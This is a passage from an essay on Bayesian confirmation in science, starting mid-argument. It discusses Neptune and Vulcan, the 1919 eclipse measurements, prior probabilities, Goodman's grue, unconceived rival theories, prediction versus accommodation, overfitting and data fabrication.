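This explains why astronomers took Neptune seriously before anyone had seen it, but it doesn't distinguish Neptune from Vulcan. Newton's theory was just as well established when Le Verrier proposed Vulcan, and he had recently succeeded with the same kind of hypothesis, so it was reasonable in both cases to try defending the theory by proposing an unseen planet.

The appeal to Neptune succeeded because astronomers could test the new assumption separately, and it passed. Adams and Le Verrier had chosen the planet's orbit to fit the motion of Uranus, so the fit alone was weak evidence that the planet existed. But observers could also use the orbit to decide where to look. If an undiscovered planet had nothing to do with Uranus's irregularities, the chance that it would lie within a degree of the predicted position along the zodiac was about 1 in 180.

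The Vulcan hypothesis failed the same kind of test. Suppose an astronomer was 90% confident that Vulcan existed, and that the searches had a 95% chance of finding it if it did. When the searches found nothing, the astronomer's confidence should have dropped to about 31%. The other 69% should then have gone to alternative explanations, including the possibility that Newton's theory was wrong.

### The 1919 eclipse

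In the famous test of general relativity, the doubtful auxiliary assumptions concerned the telescopes. Einstein's theory implied that starlight passing the edge of the sun would bend by 1.75 arcseconds. Newton's theory implied about half that, 0.87 arcseconds, if light is treated as particles that gravity attracts. Light might also not bend at all. Frank Dyson, Britain's Astronomer Royal, organized two expeditions. Andrew Crommelin and Charles Davidson went to Sobral in Brazil, and Arthur Eddington and Edwin Cottingham went to Principe, an island off West Africa.

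The astronomers photographed stars near the eclipsed sun and compared their positions with those in photographs taken when the sun was elsewhere. If gravity bends starlight, the stars should appear farther from the sun during the eclipse, and those nearest the sun should shift the most. However, a change in the telescope's focus can also shift the stars' positions in a photograph by enlarging or shrinking the whole image. To measure the bending, the astronomers had to separate these two effects.

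| Telescope | Deflection at the sun's edge, in arcseconds | Quality of the photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Sobral, 4-inch lens | 1.98 ± 0.12 | Seven sharp plates |
| Principe, astrographic | 1.61 ± 0.30 | Clouds left two useful plates |
| Sobral, astrographic | 0.93 | Blurred plates |

The margins are "probable errors," meaning the true error had an even chance of being smaller. The astrographic telescopes were larger instruments made for photographing wide areas of sky. The one at Sobral gave a value close to the Newtonian one, but Dyson, Eddington and Davidson set its result aside because they thought the sun's heat had distorted the mirror that reflected light into the telescope.

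Dorling argues that their conclusion was reasonable. The two Sobral telescopes gave conflicting results, so at least one was wrong, and the question was which fault was more probable. Suppose there was a 20% chance that heat would lower the astrographic result this much, and a 1% chance that some fault would raise the other telescope's result to about Einstein's value. The conflicting results then have a probability of 0.2 × 0.99, or 0.198, if Einstein was right, and 0.01 × 0.8, or 0.008, if the Newtonian value was right, which gives a Bayes factor of about 25 in favor of Einstein. If both faults had been equally probable, the two Sobral results together would have favored neither value.

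What the result shows about the theory therefore depends on whether the astronomers had good reason to suspect one telescope more than the other. Dorling notes that nobody investigated whether the smaller telescope's mirror might have distorted in the opposite direction. John Earman and Clark Glymour argued in 1980 that the measurements were less decisive than the astronomers had announced. Later writers used the episode as an example of scientists choosing data to fit a theory, and they usually suspected Eddington, who already believed in general relativity.

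The historian Daniel Kennefick has defended the astronomers. Dyson, not Eddington, oversaw the analysis of the Sobral plates, and he was the more skeptical of the two about Einstein's theory. When the Sobral observers developed some of the plates that night, they noticed that the focus had changed. No one had measured a deflection yet, so their reason for distrusting the plates didn't depend on the result.

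The astronomers also reported that if the heat had blurred the images without changing their scale, the same plates would give about 1.52 arcseconds instead of 0.93. They couldn't tell whether the scale had changed, so these plates were poor evidence for either theory. Astronomers remeasured the plates with modern equipment in 1979 and obtained 1.55 ± 0.34 arcseconds.

Giving the blurred plates little weight would have been better than leaving them out, but it would hardly have changed the answer. If we keep the original value of 0.93, give it the 1979 margin of error, and weight all three results by their precision, the average is about 1.8 arcseconds, which is still close to Einstein's prediction and about twice the Newtonian value.

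## Prior probabilities and rivals nobody has thought of

People who agree about a measurement may still disagree about how probable it makes a theory, because they started with different priors. Suppose three people see a theory's predictions succeed and agree that each success has a Bayes factor of 20 and is independent of the others. The table shows how probable each should then consider the theory.

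| Prior | After one success | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.999 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.998 | 0.9999 |

The prior matters most when a theory has passed few tests. After one success, the person who started at 0.001 still thinks the theory is almost certainly false, while the person who started at 0.5 thinks it is almost certainly true. After three successes, they all think it is probably true.

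### What could fix a prior

Subjective Bayesians require only that priors obey the rules of probability. The usual objection, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that this permits too much. It allows priors that would lead someone who has seen three black ravens to expect all the rest to be white. Colin Howson replied that deductive logic doesn't determine which premises we start from either. That is a fair defense of the rules, but when evidence is scarce, a person's conclusion still depends mostly on their prior.

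Objective Bayesians add further rules. The best known is the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when we have no more reason to expect one than another. It gives each face of a symmetrical die a probability of 1/6. But it can assign different probabilities to the same possibility, depending on how we describe the alternatives. Suppose we know only that the side of a square is between 1 and 4 centimeters long. If all lengths are equally probable, the chance that the side is under 2 centimeters is 1/3. If all areas between 1 and 16 square centimeters are equally probable, the chance is 3/15, or 1/5.

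Harold Jeffreys and E. T. Jaynes looked for rules that give the same answer when we change the units or the way we describe a quantity. For the square, such a rule gives equal probability to ranges whose endpoints have the same ratio, so a side between 1 and 2 centimeters is as probable as one between 2 and 4. The answer is then 1/2 whether we use lengths or areas. It is harder to see what the corresponding rule would be for theories. An astronomer in 1919 who divided her confidence evenly among Einstein's value, the Newtonian value and no bending would have given Einstein's value 1/3. If she had first divided it evenly between bending and no bending, and then divided the half for bending evenly between the two values, she would have given Einstein's value 1/4.

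John Maynard Keynes raised a different objection. Suppose one urn holds five white balls and five black ones, and another holds ten balls in an unknown mix of the two colors. Indifference gives drawing a white ball a probability of 0.5 in both cases, even though we know much more about the first urn. Some Bayesians therefore allow a range of probabilities instead of a single number. In the table, one success turns a prior range of 0.001 to 0.5 into a posterior range of 0.02 to 0.95. Giving a range is more honest than picking a number, but someone who starts with the whole range from 0 to 1 will still have that range after any number of successes.

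Many scientists would give simpler theories higher priors. Earman and Salmon use Boyle's law to explain why some preference of this kind seems necessary. The law implies that doubling the pressure on a gas halves its volume if the temperature stays the same. Suppose a gas fills 1 cubic foot at a pressure of 1 atmosphere and half a cubic foot at 2 atmospheres. These two points fit Boyle's curve, but they also fit a straight line, on which the gas would have no volume at 3 atmospheres. A third measurement rules out the line, but infinitely many wavy curves still pass through all three points. More measurements would rule out some of these curves but still leave infinitely many others.

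What counts as simple depends partly on the language we use. Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, points out that one can define a new symbol that combines all of a theory's equations and write the theory as "this symbol equals zero." He proposes counting only formulations built from quantities we can measure directly, with each result covering a single unbroken range. This may exclude the trick, but a prior that favors simpler theories also needs some reason to think they are more often true. Scorzato does not try to show that they are, and offers his proposal as a description of how scientists choose theories.

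Simplicity may also compete with other merits. Tulodziecki, in *Underdetermination and Theoretical Virtues*, argues that in real scientific disputes each serious rival has some of the qualities that scientists value, so no general rule about these qualities can decide between them. In the case of the Higgs boson, for example, the standard model was simpler, but minimal supersymmetry gave a more specific prediction of the particle's mass.

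Priors can also come from the track record of similar theories. When Le Verrier proposed that an unseen planet, Vulcan, was disturbing Mercury's orbit, astronomers could cite the recent discovery of Neptune as a success for the same kind of hypothesis. But the Vulcan hypothesis also belonged to the larger class of ad hoc assumptions, which have succeeded less often. The prior therefore depends on which class we choose, and a theory unlike any before it may not belong to a useful one.

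### Green and grue

In the 1940s and 1950s, Nelson Goodman showed that evidence alone is not enough to choose between theories. An object is "grue" if it is green and observed before the year 2100, or blue and not observed before then. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" both imply these observations, so the Bayes factor between them is 1, and no number of green emeralds observed before 2100 will change their relative odds. Yet the grue hypothesis implies that every emerald first observed from 2100 onward will be blue.

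Goodman argued that mentioning a date is no reason to exclude "grue", because which definitions mention a date depends on the words we start with. Something is "bleen" if it is blue and observed before 2100, or green and not observed before then. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define "green" as grue if observed before 2100 and bleen otherwise, so their definition of "green" would mention a date. A threshold isn't always suspicious either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Howson's example of water, which is solid below 0 degrees Celsius and liquid above it.

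Giving rival hypotheses equal priors to stay neutral doesn't help, because it can still commit someone to a strong opinion. Suppose someone considers ten hypotheses about the emeralds that nobody observes before 2100, each saying that they are all a particular color, and green is one of the ten colors. If this person gives the hypotheses equal priors, then however many green emeralds they see before 2100, they will remain 90% confident that the next one observed after that date will not be green.

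Goodman's solution was to prefer words that people have long used in generalizations, such as "green." This describes what we do but doesn't explain why our habits should be a guide to the color of emeralds. Scorzato notes that seventy years later, no solution is widely accepted.

Norton thinks it is a mistake to look for a universal rule of induction. In his view, facts about the subject justify each good inductive inference. A chemist who finds that a few samples of bismuth melt at 271 degrees Celsius can infer that all bismuth does. If a few samples of wax melt at 91 degrees, it would be rash to infer that all wax does. The two inferences have the same form, so their form can't explain why one is better. Norton's explanation is that samples of a chemical element usually have the same melting point, whereas "wax" covers many different mixtures. The same approach would justify preferring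 "green" to "grue," because an emerald's color depends on traces of elements such as chromium, and we know of no way for the date to affect those traces.

Norton applies this to probability too. He thinks that Bayesian reasoning is appropriate where facts support it, for example when doctors have counted patients, but that no set of probabilities can represent a complete lack of evidence. The puzzle about the square is one reason to think so.

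Critics object that we learned the facts about elements by induction, which must rest on further facts, and so on. Norton answers that scientific facts support one another in a network with no bottom layer. Even if that is right, his account helps most where scientists already know a lot. A Bayesian can also accept much of his account by using the facts about bismuth and wax to set the priors. For a new theory about something unfamiliar, scientists may have few relevant facts to use on either approach.

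### Will more evidence bring people together?

Subjective Bayesians often reply that differences in priors eventually become negligible as evidence accumulates. Several theorems support this reply, including those of David Blackwell and Lester Dubins (1962) and Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir (1982). Roughly, suppose two people obey the rules of probability, conditionalize on the same evidence, and agree about which outcomes have zero probability. Then each must be certain that their opinions will converge as the evidence grows without end.

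The proofs require people to agree about what is possible because conditionalization can't raise a probability of zero. Someone who is completely certain that a coin is fair will stay certain even if it lands heads a thousand times in a row. The proofs also extend the addition rule for probabilities to infinitely many possibilities, an extension some Bayesians reject.

The theorems also typically guarantee agreement only about predictions. Rudolf Carnap favored priors on which a generalization about infinitely many things, such as "all crows are black," keeps a probability of zero however many black crows we see. A person with those priors could come to agree with everyone else about the next crow and still disagree about the law. In other cases no evidence could settle the matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* describes Bas van Fraassen's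 example of two versions of Newton's physics, one in which the universe as a whole is at rest and one in which it moves at a constant speed in some direction. Both imply the same observations, so people who start with different odds between them will keep those odds whatever they observe.

For a theory with few tests, the main difficulty is that the theorems don't show how long agreement will take. Evidence can even increase disagreement for a while. In the table, two people with priors of 0.001 and 0.5 differ by about 0.5 before any test, 0.93 after one success, 0.71 after two, and 0.11 after three. If the theory can be tested only once and it passes, they will end up further apart than they began.

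*The Problem of the Priors, or Posteriors?* (2025) argues that priors should be chosen so that posteriors converge to the truth, and it uses this requirement to justify preferring simpler theories. The requirement would exclude some unreasonable priors. But Carnap objected that long-run requirements in general don't constrain what we should believe in the short run. Defenders can combine the requirement with other rules, but those rules would then mostly determine what we should believe after only one or two tests.

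### The catch-all

So far, everyone has agreed that each success has a Bayes factor of 20. To calculate that factor, they need P(E given not-T). Philosophers call not-T the catch-all because it covers every rival. Suppose T has one known rival, T1, and let U stand for all the rivals that nobody has thought of. Then P(E given not-T) is an average, weighted by how probable the rivals are:

P(E given not-T) = [P(T1) × P(E given T1) + P(U) × P(E given U)] / [P(T1) + P(U)]

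Suppose T and T1 each have a prior of 0.4, which leaves 0.2 for U. T implies E, and T1 gives E a probability of 0.05. Nobody can calculate P(E given U) because nobody knows which theories U contains, so the table uses three possible values.

| P(E given U) | P(E given not-T) | Bayes factor for T against not-T | P(T given E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 20 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 5 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 2.7 | 0.65 |

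In the last row, further successes of the same kind would eliminate T1 but could never raise the probability of T above 0.67, because U would predict them as well as T does. The prior of 0.2 for U is also a guess.

Most theories in U would probably predict E badly, as most theories that people have thought of do. But the average can still be high if U contains one fairly probable theory that predicts E as well as T does. John Stuart Mill warned in the nineteenth century that many hypotheses might account for the known facts equally well, including ones that "our minds are unfitted to conceive." Duhem similarly argued that an experiment refuting the particle theory of light would not prove the wave theory, because light might be something else.

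### Stanford's argument from history

The philosopher Kyle Stanford (2001), in *Refusing the Devil's Bargain*, argued that the history of science gives us reason to take unconceived rivals seriously. He claimed that there have usually been rivals about as well supported by the evidence available at the time as the accepted theory, and that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of them. He didn't rely on rivals that imply exactly the same observations as the accepted theory, since there are few convincing examples.

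One of Stanford's examples is the series of theories of motion from Aristotle to Descartes, Newton and present-day physics. The evidence for each earlier theory also supported the later ones, which nobody had yet conceived. Almost all the planetary observations that supported Newton's theory in 1800 fit general relativity equally well. An astronomer calculating P(E given not-T) in 1800 would have left out general relativity, the most important rival. Stanford infers that today's scientists are probably missing serious rivals too.

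In *Pyrrhic Victories for Scientific Realism* (2003), Stanford says that the argument properly applies to beliefs that people reach by eliminating competitors. Ruling out every known rival establishes a theory as true only if the true theory was among the candidates.

Philip Kitcher replies that critics should produce a rival, and scientists will then consider whether it is serious. This is sensible advice about which theory to work with, but it doesn't tell us how confident to be in that theory. In Bayesian terms, his reply amounts to giving U a probability of nearly zero until someone states one of the theories it covers, and Stanford's examples suggest that this would often have been a mistake.

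Dellsén, in *Realism and the Absence of Rivals*, accepts that some theories probably have unconceived rivals but denies that all are equally at risk. The risk depends on how long scientists have accepted the theory and on what their community is like, since a failure to find rivals is stronger evidence that none exist if many people would probably have found them. This seems right, but it helps old, heavily studied theories much more than new ones in small fields.

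In *What you don't know can't hurt you* (2007), Chakravartty grants that scientists miss rival theories but argues that parts of their own theories can still be trustworthy. Physicists from J. J. Thomson to Niels Bohr had very different theories of the electron, but all of them thought it had negative charge. Chakravartty thinks we should believe in properties like charge, which experimenters understand well enough to manipulate systematically.

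Stanford worries about such replies because the lasting parts of a theory are easy to pick out afterward but hard to pick out at the time. James Clerk Maxwell and other nineteenth-century physicists considered whether light waves could travel without a mechanical medium, the ether, and concluded that they could not. Physicists later gave up the ether and kept much of the rest of the theory. Chakravartty's test handles this case better than a test based on what physicists considered essential, because nobody had learned to manipulate the ether. But it offers little support for theories about things that nobody can manipulate.

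Perhaps scientists can sometimes cover every possibility by testing a more modest claim, as Sherri Roush argued they did for atoms. Stanford (2009), in *Scientific Realism, the Atomic Theory, and the Catch-All Hypothesis*, disagrees about atoms and doubts that the strategy will generally work for fundamental theories. We may be able to test the denial of a modest claim, but evidence for the claim needn't support the rest of the theory, as with Mayo's smaller claims about starlight.

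### Comparing only the theories we have

One way to avoid the catch-all is to compare two stated theories:

P(T1 given E) / P(T2 given E) = [P(T1) / P(T2)] × [P(E given T1) / P(E given T2)]

This formula doesn't refer to unconceived rivals. Likelihoodists drop the priors as well. They hold that evidence favors whichever theory made it more probable, and that the Bayes factor measures how strongly. People with different priors can then agree on how strongly an experiment's result favors one theory over another.

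However, likelihoods alone are never enough to decide whether to believe a theory. Elliott Sober, who defends comparing theories by their likelihoods, gives the example of a noise in the attic. The hypothesis that gremlins are bowling up there makes the noise very probable, but hearing it shouldn't convince anyone that there are gremlins. Likelihoodists also have to accept that green emeralds don't favor "all emeralds are green" over "all emeralds are grue," since both imply the observations. And they can't always avoid priors, because the likelihood of a theory with adjustable settings, like the theory with a dial, depends on how probable each setting was beforehand.

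Abner Shimony and Wesley Salmon proposed keeping the priors but restricting them to the theories under consideration. Suppose a scientist has two theories and thinks the second is twice as probable as the first. Assuming that one of them is true, the first has a probability of 1/3. Then someone proposes a new theory, which she considers as probable as the other two combined. Assuming that one of the three is true, the first theory's probability is now 1/6, while the odds between the two old theories stay at 1 to 2. This explains how a theory can lose support when a rival appears, even without new evidence. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a new theory might change the odds between the old ones, because it might imply one of them as a special case and so make that one more credible than the other.

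John Earman objected that people have to make decisions, and for that they need to know how probable a theory is without assuming that one of the candidates is true. Some decision theorists reply that people always make decisions on simplifying assumptions, since they can't consider everything. That is reasonable when little depends on the assumption, but whether to believe a theory depends heavily on whether one of the candidates is true. If a theory has a probability of 0.95 assuming that one of them is, and there is a 50% chance that none is, its probability without that assumption is only about 0.48.

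## Predicting evidence versus fitting a theory to it

Many people are more impressed when a theory predicts a result than when someone builds the theory to fit a result they already have, which philosophers call accommodation. Predictivism is the view that predicted evidence supports a theory more than accommodated evidence does. Bayes' theorem includes the theory's prior probability and how probable the evidence is under the theory and its rivals, but it has no term for whether the scientist who proposed the theory already had the evidence.

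Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, use the example of a dishonest scientist to illustrate the intuition that predicting evidence supports a theory more than accommodating it does. She gathers evidence in secret, adjusts her theory to fit it, publicly predicts the result, and then obtains it again. If accommodation were as good as prediction, her lie would have no bearing on how well the evidence supports her theory.

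The dispute goes back to the nineteenth century. William Whewell, an English philosopher, thought that a theory that successfully predicted something surprising had to be true, because luck could not explain its success. John Stuart Mill answered that such successes were "well calculated to impress the ignorant vulgar" and should carry little weight with scientists. In 1921 Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He thought people believe in it because someone who proposes a hypothesis before seeing the data usually has another reason for it, drawn from earlier knowledge. That reason and the data together make a stronger case than the data alone. But if the hypothesis was only a guess, Keynes thought, it gains no support from having been proposed before the data were seen.

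Whewell's conclusion is too strong, because a false theory can also imply a surprising truth. This leaves open whether the same evidence can support the same theory more strongly when the theorist did not build the theory around it.

### New evidence and unused evidence

Popper and his follower Imre Lakatos counted evidence as novel if nobody knew it when the theory was constructed. This makes support depend on when the evidence became known, which gives odd results. Astronomers had known about the shift in Mercury's orbit for decades before general relativity explained it, yet physicists still took it as strong support. Most philosophers now use a different definition, which developed from a 1973 proposal by Elie Zahar. Evidence is use-novel if the theory implies it and the theorist did not use it to build the theory. This includes any implied evidence that was unknown when the theory was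 built, but can also include evidence that was already well known.

Alan Musgrave raised a puzzle about this definition. One scientist builds a theory to fit two sets of data. Another independently arrives at the same theory using only the first set, and correctly predicts the second. It seems strange to say that the second set supports the theory for one scientist but not for the other. Jarrett Leplin objected more generally that a theorist's hopes and intentions have nothing to do with how good the theory is.

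These objections count most against strong predictivism, the view that prediction is better in itself. Weak predictivists think a successful prediction matters because it is a sign of something else, such as a theory's simplicity or a theorist's skill. They can answer Musgrave's puzzle by treating the second scientist's success as further evidence, which anyone who hears of it can use, including the first scientist.

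Weak predictivism also gives a modest role to when the evidence was found. It is often hard to find out which facts a theorist used, and theorists may not know themselves. Schindler points out in *Predictivism and avoidance of ad hoc-ness* that evidence nobody had when a theory was constructed cannot have influenced its construction. Evidence found later can therefore reassure us that the theory was not built to fit it, even if the timing has no value of its own.

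Musgrave proposed a third kind of novelty, in which a theory's prediction is novel if the best available rival does not imply it. In Bayesian terms, this novelty depends on how probable the evidence is under the rival, not on when the evidence became known or what the theorist intended.

### Can evidence support a theory built to fit it?

The most extreme form of predictivism is the view that evidence gives no support to a theory built to fit it. Ronald Giere argued for this in 1984 on the grounds that such evidence "had no chance of refuting the hypothesis."

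Colin Howson answered with the example of an urn that contains black and white tickets in an unknown proportion. We draw a ticket, note its color, and put it back, 1,000 times. Suppose that 620 of the draws are black, and we therefore propose that between 59% and 65% of the tickets are black. We built this hypothesis entirely from the data, yet the data support it very well. If every proportion was equally probable at first, the draws raise the hypothesis's probability from 6% to about 95%.

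Mayo found an ambiguity in Giere's reasoning that a hypothesis built from data will fit them "no matter what." The phrase can mean that the hypothesis will fit whatever the data turn out to be, which is true, or that it will fit whether or not the hypothesis is true, which is false. Her example is a teacher who averages a class's test scores and announces the result as a hypothesis about the class's average. The procedure was bound to produce a hypothesis that fits the scores, but there is almost no way for that hypothesis to fit them and be false.

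Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, adds that Giere's view has absurd consequences. Suppose a theory has predicted a long series of results, and a scientist then modifies it to fit one more result while still fitting the others. On Giere's view, none of the results would support the new version, because the scientist built it to fit them all, but the old version would keep its support even though it fits fewer of them.

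### Setting a free parameter

In the urn example, we assumed that every draw had the same chance of being black and only had to estimate that chance. Scientists are often less sure of the general theory whose details they are filling in. John Worrall's account of accommodation is about these cases.

Worrall divides a theory into a core and a set of free parameters, which are quantities whose values the core does not specify. The core of the wave theory of light is that light is a wave, but this does not specify the wavelength of the yellow light from a sodium lamp. A physicist can calculate that from a double-slit experiment, because the wavelength equals the spacing of the bright bands times the distance between the slits, divided by the distance to the screen. If the slits are 0.5 millimeters apart, the screen is 2 meters away, and the bands are 2.36 millimeters apart, the wavelength is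 590 nanometers.

The spacing of the bands strongly supports the specific theory that sodium light has a wavelength of 590 nanometers, but only for someone who already accepts the core theory that light is a wave. Worrall calls this conditional confirmation. The spacing does not support the core itself, which would have fitted a different spacing equally well with a different wavelength. But the physicist can now use the 590-nanometer wavelength to predict the pattern from a single slit. If that prediction succeeds, it supports both the specific theory and the core.

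Choi's *Preregistration and Predictivism* presents one of Worrall's favorite examples. The nineteenth-century naturalist Philip Gosse believed that God had created the Earth only thousands of years ago, and explained fossils by adding that God had created them already looking millions of years old. The fossils give creationists a reason to adopt Gosse's version of creationism, but don't give anyone else a reason to become a creationist.

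Bayes' theorem leads to the same distinction. Suppose that a theory, like the one with the dial, has 20 equally probable settings, each implying a different result, and that its core has a prior of 0.5. If the core is false, all 20 results are equally probable. Result 7 then occurs.

| | Before | After result 7 | After a further prediction succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core theory | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
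| Core theory with setting 7 | 0.025 | 0.5 | 0.95 |

Result 7 makes the specific version 20 times as probable but does not change the probability of the core. The last column adds a second result, which the specific version implies and which would have had a probability of 0.05 if the core were false. Nobody can adjust the parameter to fit this second result, so the core also becomes more probable.

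The calculation also shows that Worrall's rule does not always hold. Evidence used to set a parameter leaves the core's probability unchanged only if the core's rivals made that evidence as probable, on average, as the core did. In Young's experiment, for instance, the core implies that bands will appear whatever the wavelength, and only their spacing depends on it. One photograph can therefore support the core by showing bands and also be used to set the wavelength from their spacing.

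Worrall holds that how long people have known the evidence doesn't affect whether it supports a theory. Astronomers had known since antiquity that Mars sometimes seems to move backward across the sky. On Copernicus's theory, this happens because the Earth overtakes Mars as both circle the sun. Ptolemy's followers, who placed the Earth at the center, had to add a smaller circle to the planet's path and adjust it to fit the observations. Worrall concludes that the backward motion supported the core of Copernicus's theory but not the core of Ptolemy's.

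Schindler notes that Worrall has defended two incompatible versions of this account. In the first, evidence loses value if the theorist used it to build the theory. In the second, it loses value only if it is needed to set a free parameter in the theory. Worrall came to insist on the second version, calling his account "at root a logical theory of confirmation." It is the better of the two, because anyone can check a theory for free parameters without knowing how its author developed it. But on that version, the distinction between prediction and accommodation is no longer the important one, because a known fact that follows from the theory's core without adjustment supports that core as well as a new discovery does.

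### Overfitting

Free parameters cause further trouble when measurements contain random errors, or noise. A curve with enough adjustable numbers can pass through every data point, but it will then fit the errors as well as the underlying pattern, and the errors will be different in new data. Statisticians call this overfitting. Hitchcock and Sober, in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that accommodation is a bad method only when it fails to guard against this risk.

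Their argument uses a result by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike. He showed how to estimate how well a family of curves, such as all straight lines, will predict new data:

Akaike score = log P(data given the best-fitting curve in the family) − k

Here k is the number of adjustable numbers in the family, and a higher score is better. The first term measures how closely the family fits the data. The second corrects for the closer fit that comes from adding adjustable numbers, even when the family is no nearer the truth. On average, an unnecessary adjustable number improves the first term by half a unit for the existing data and worsens it by half a unit for new data, so Akaike subtracts one unit for each adjustable number.

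Suppose a scientist has 20 measurements whose errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The log term is then minus half the sum of the squared distances between the points and the curve, plus a constant that is the same for every family.

| Family of curves | Adjustable numbers | Sum of squared distances | Log term | Akaike score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight lines | 2 | 18 | −9 | **−11** |
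| Ninth-degree polynomials | 10 | 10 | −5 | −15 |
| Nineteenth-degree polynomials | 20 | 0 | 0 | −20 |

The last family has the worst score, even though it contains a curve that fits the data perfectly. The straight line misses most of the points but will probably predict new ones best.

Hitchcock and Sober apply this to two imaginary scientists. Penny Predictor builds her theory from part of the data and predicts the rest accurately. Annie Accommodator builds hers from all the data. If Penny had overfitted the first part, she would probably have predicted the second part badly, so her success is evidence that she did not overfit. Annie's close fit is not similar evidence, because an overfitted theory would also fit the data closely.

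Whether this makes Penny's theory better depends on what else we know. If she and Annie propose the same theory, its prospects are the same whoever proposed it. If their theories differ but we can calculate both Akaike scores, we should compare the scores, and the history of how the theories were developed gives us no further reason to prefer either. Penny's success favors her theory when we can't see how the two theories were constructed. But because Annie used more data, her estimates should usually be more accurate than Penny's if she was careful about overfitting.

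Douglas and Magnus object that this argument is about finding patterns in data, not about theories that explain the patterns. One of Hitchcock and Sober's own examples is a woman who measures her desk and concludes that it is about 150 centimeters wide. Hitchcock and Sober reply in effect that a theory's general picture can work like a family of curves, with details that scientists adjust to fit the data. The analogy is reasonable, but nobody has a rule for counting the adjustable parts of Copernicus's theory as exactly as we can count a polynomial's coefficients.

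The same distinction applies to machine learning, where any output is called a "prediction." Pizzochero and Ratti (2026), in *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, argue that most correct outputs are closer to accommodations, because even new inputs usually share patterns with the model's training data.

### What a successful prediction shows about the predictor

Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, defends predictivism with a different kind of example. Someone tosses a coin 99 times and gets an irregular series of heads and tails. One person, the accommodator, looks at the results, repeats them, and adds that the 100th toss will be heads. Another person, the predictor, wrote down results for all 100 tosses before the first one, including heads for the 100th, and the first 99 have turned out to be right. Both now hold the same theory, and it fits the same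 evidence. Yet nearly everyone would trust the predictor about the last toss and give the accommodator an even chance of being right.

Maher explains this by asking whether each person has a reliable method of predicting tosses. Someone without one has a (1/2)^99 chance, or roughly 1 in 10^30, of predicting 99 tosses correctly. Suppose we initially think that only one person in a billion has a method that never fails. After the 99 successes, the odds that the predictor is one of those people are about 6 × 10^20 to 1. The accommodator would have matched the first 99 tosses with or without a method, so the match has a Bayes factor of 1, and the chance that this person has a reliable method is still one in a billion.

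If T is the theory and E is the first 99 results, it follows that

P(T given E, and the theorist predicted E) > P(T given E, and the theorist accommodated E)

Maher first assumed that a method is either perfect or no better than chance, but later showed that the result also holds for methods of intermediate reliability.

The argument is sound, but it needs a long record of success. Someone who started with a one-in-a-billion chance that the method is reliable should, after ten correct predictions, still put that chance at only about one in a million. We also need to know how many people tried. If a million people each guess 20 tosses, we should expect about one to get every toss right by luck. Syrjänen (2022), in *The Epistemic Role of Prediction in Science*, makes a related point about science. Many researchers compete for successful predictions over a long time, so some will succeed with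 false theories, and those are the researchers people will hear about.

Marc Lange changed the example so that the 99 results alternate strictly between tails and heads. We would then trust the accommodator nearly as much as the predictor. Lange takes this to suggest that our trust depends on whether the theory's parts belong together or form an arbitrary list, like "light is a wave and the Earth is a disc."

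Roger White compares theorists to archers. If a theory fits data that the theorist did not design it to fit, that is evidence that her way of choosing theories is well aimed at the truth.

Eric Barnes focuses on who is willing to endorse a theory rather than who built it. A scientist who endorses a theory before the evidence is available must have other reasons for believing it, and if the prediction succeeds, those reasons gain support too.

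In *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, Worrall replies that Maher's examples reveal no scientifically significant role for the order of theory and evidence. The coin example does differ from most science, because we have no idea how the predictor does it and can judge only by the record of success. A physicist who predicts how far starlight will bend publishes the derivation, and other physicists can judge the theory from that. A predictor's record matters more in a field where outsiders, or even colleagues, can't follow the reasoning.

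### Explaining the difference by priors

Howson used Bayes' theorem to develop Keynes's explanation. Suppose two rival theories each have a prior probability of 0.2. The first implies the evidence. The second has a parameter with ten equally probable settings, only one of which implies the evidence. Once a scientist has chosen that setting, the second theory also implies the evidence, but its prior with that setting was only 0.02. The evidence has the same likelihood under both, so it multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, and the first theory stays ten times as probable as the second with that setting.

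Howson concludes that the theory that predicted the evidence ends up more probable because it had a higher prior, and that prediction itself contributes nothing. This is a good reason to reject strong predictivism. It is less clear that Howson disagrees with Worrall, since both trace the weakness of accommodation to free parameters. Robin Collins, another critic of predictivism, accepts that we can learn something about a theory's structure from knowing whether it predicted or accommodated its data.

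Syrjänen goes further and argues that novel predictions have at best modest advantages, and only in limited circumstances. Accommodation carries risks such as overfitting, but prediction has its own problems, and a theory can often make up for the difference by accommodating more data. Predictivists also seem to think that a theory would be better supported if its author had known less, which is strange because scientists should normally use all the evidence they have. Syrjänen thinks we should assess the theory's own predictive performance, for example how specific its predictions are and how much they cover.

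### Faked data

Dellsén argues that accommodation even has an advantage over prediction, because scientists have less reason to fake data that a theory accommodates. A scientist who has announced a prediction may gain from its success, and so has a motive to invent or alter results. When the data come first, the scientist can build a hypothesis to fit them without faking anything.

The next step applies Jeffrey's rule for uncertain evidence, as in the smudged test strip example. Suppose a theory would have a probability of 0.8 if a set of data were accurate and 0.3 if it were not. If we are 98% confident in the data because the theory accommodated them, the theory's probability is 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.3, or 0.79. If we are 93% confident because the theory predicted them, its probability is about 0.77.

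Dellsén cites a 2009 analysis of surveys in which about 2% of scientists admitted fabricating, falsifying or modifying data, and 14% said they knew of colleagues who had. He also mentions Gregor Mendel, whose theory of inheritance implied that yellow peas should outnumber green ones by 3 to 1 in a certain generation. Mendel reported a ratio of 3.01 to 1. In 1936 the statistician R. A. Fisher concluded that someone had falsified most of Mendel's data to match what Mendel expected.

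The advantage disappears if you gathered the data yourself, and it shrinks if others can easily check them. Dellsén doesn't deny that prediction has advantages too. He thinks that most cases involve both kinds of advantage, with no obvious way to tell which is greater, and that this may be why scientists often seem not to favor predictions.

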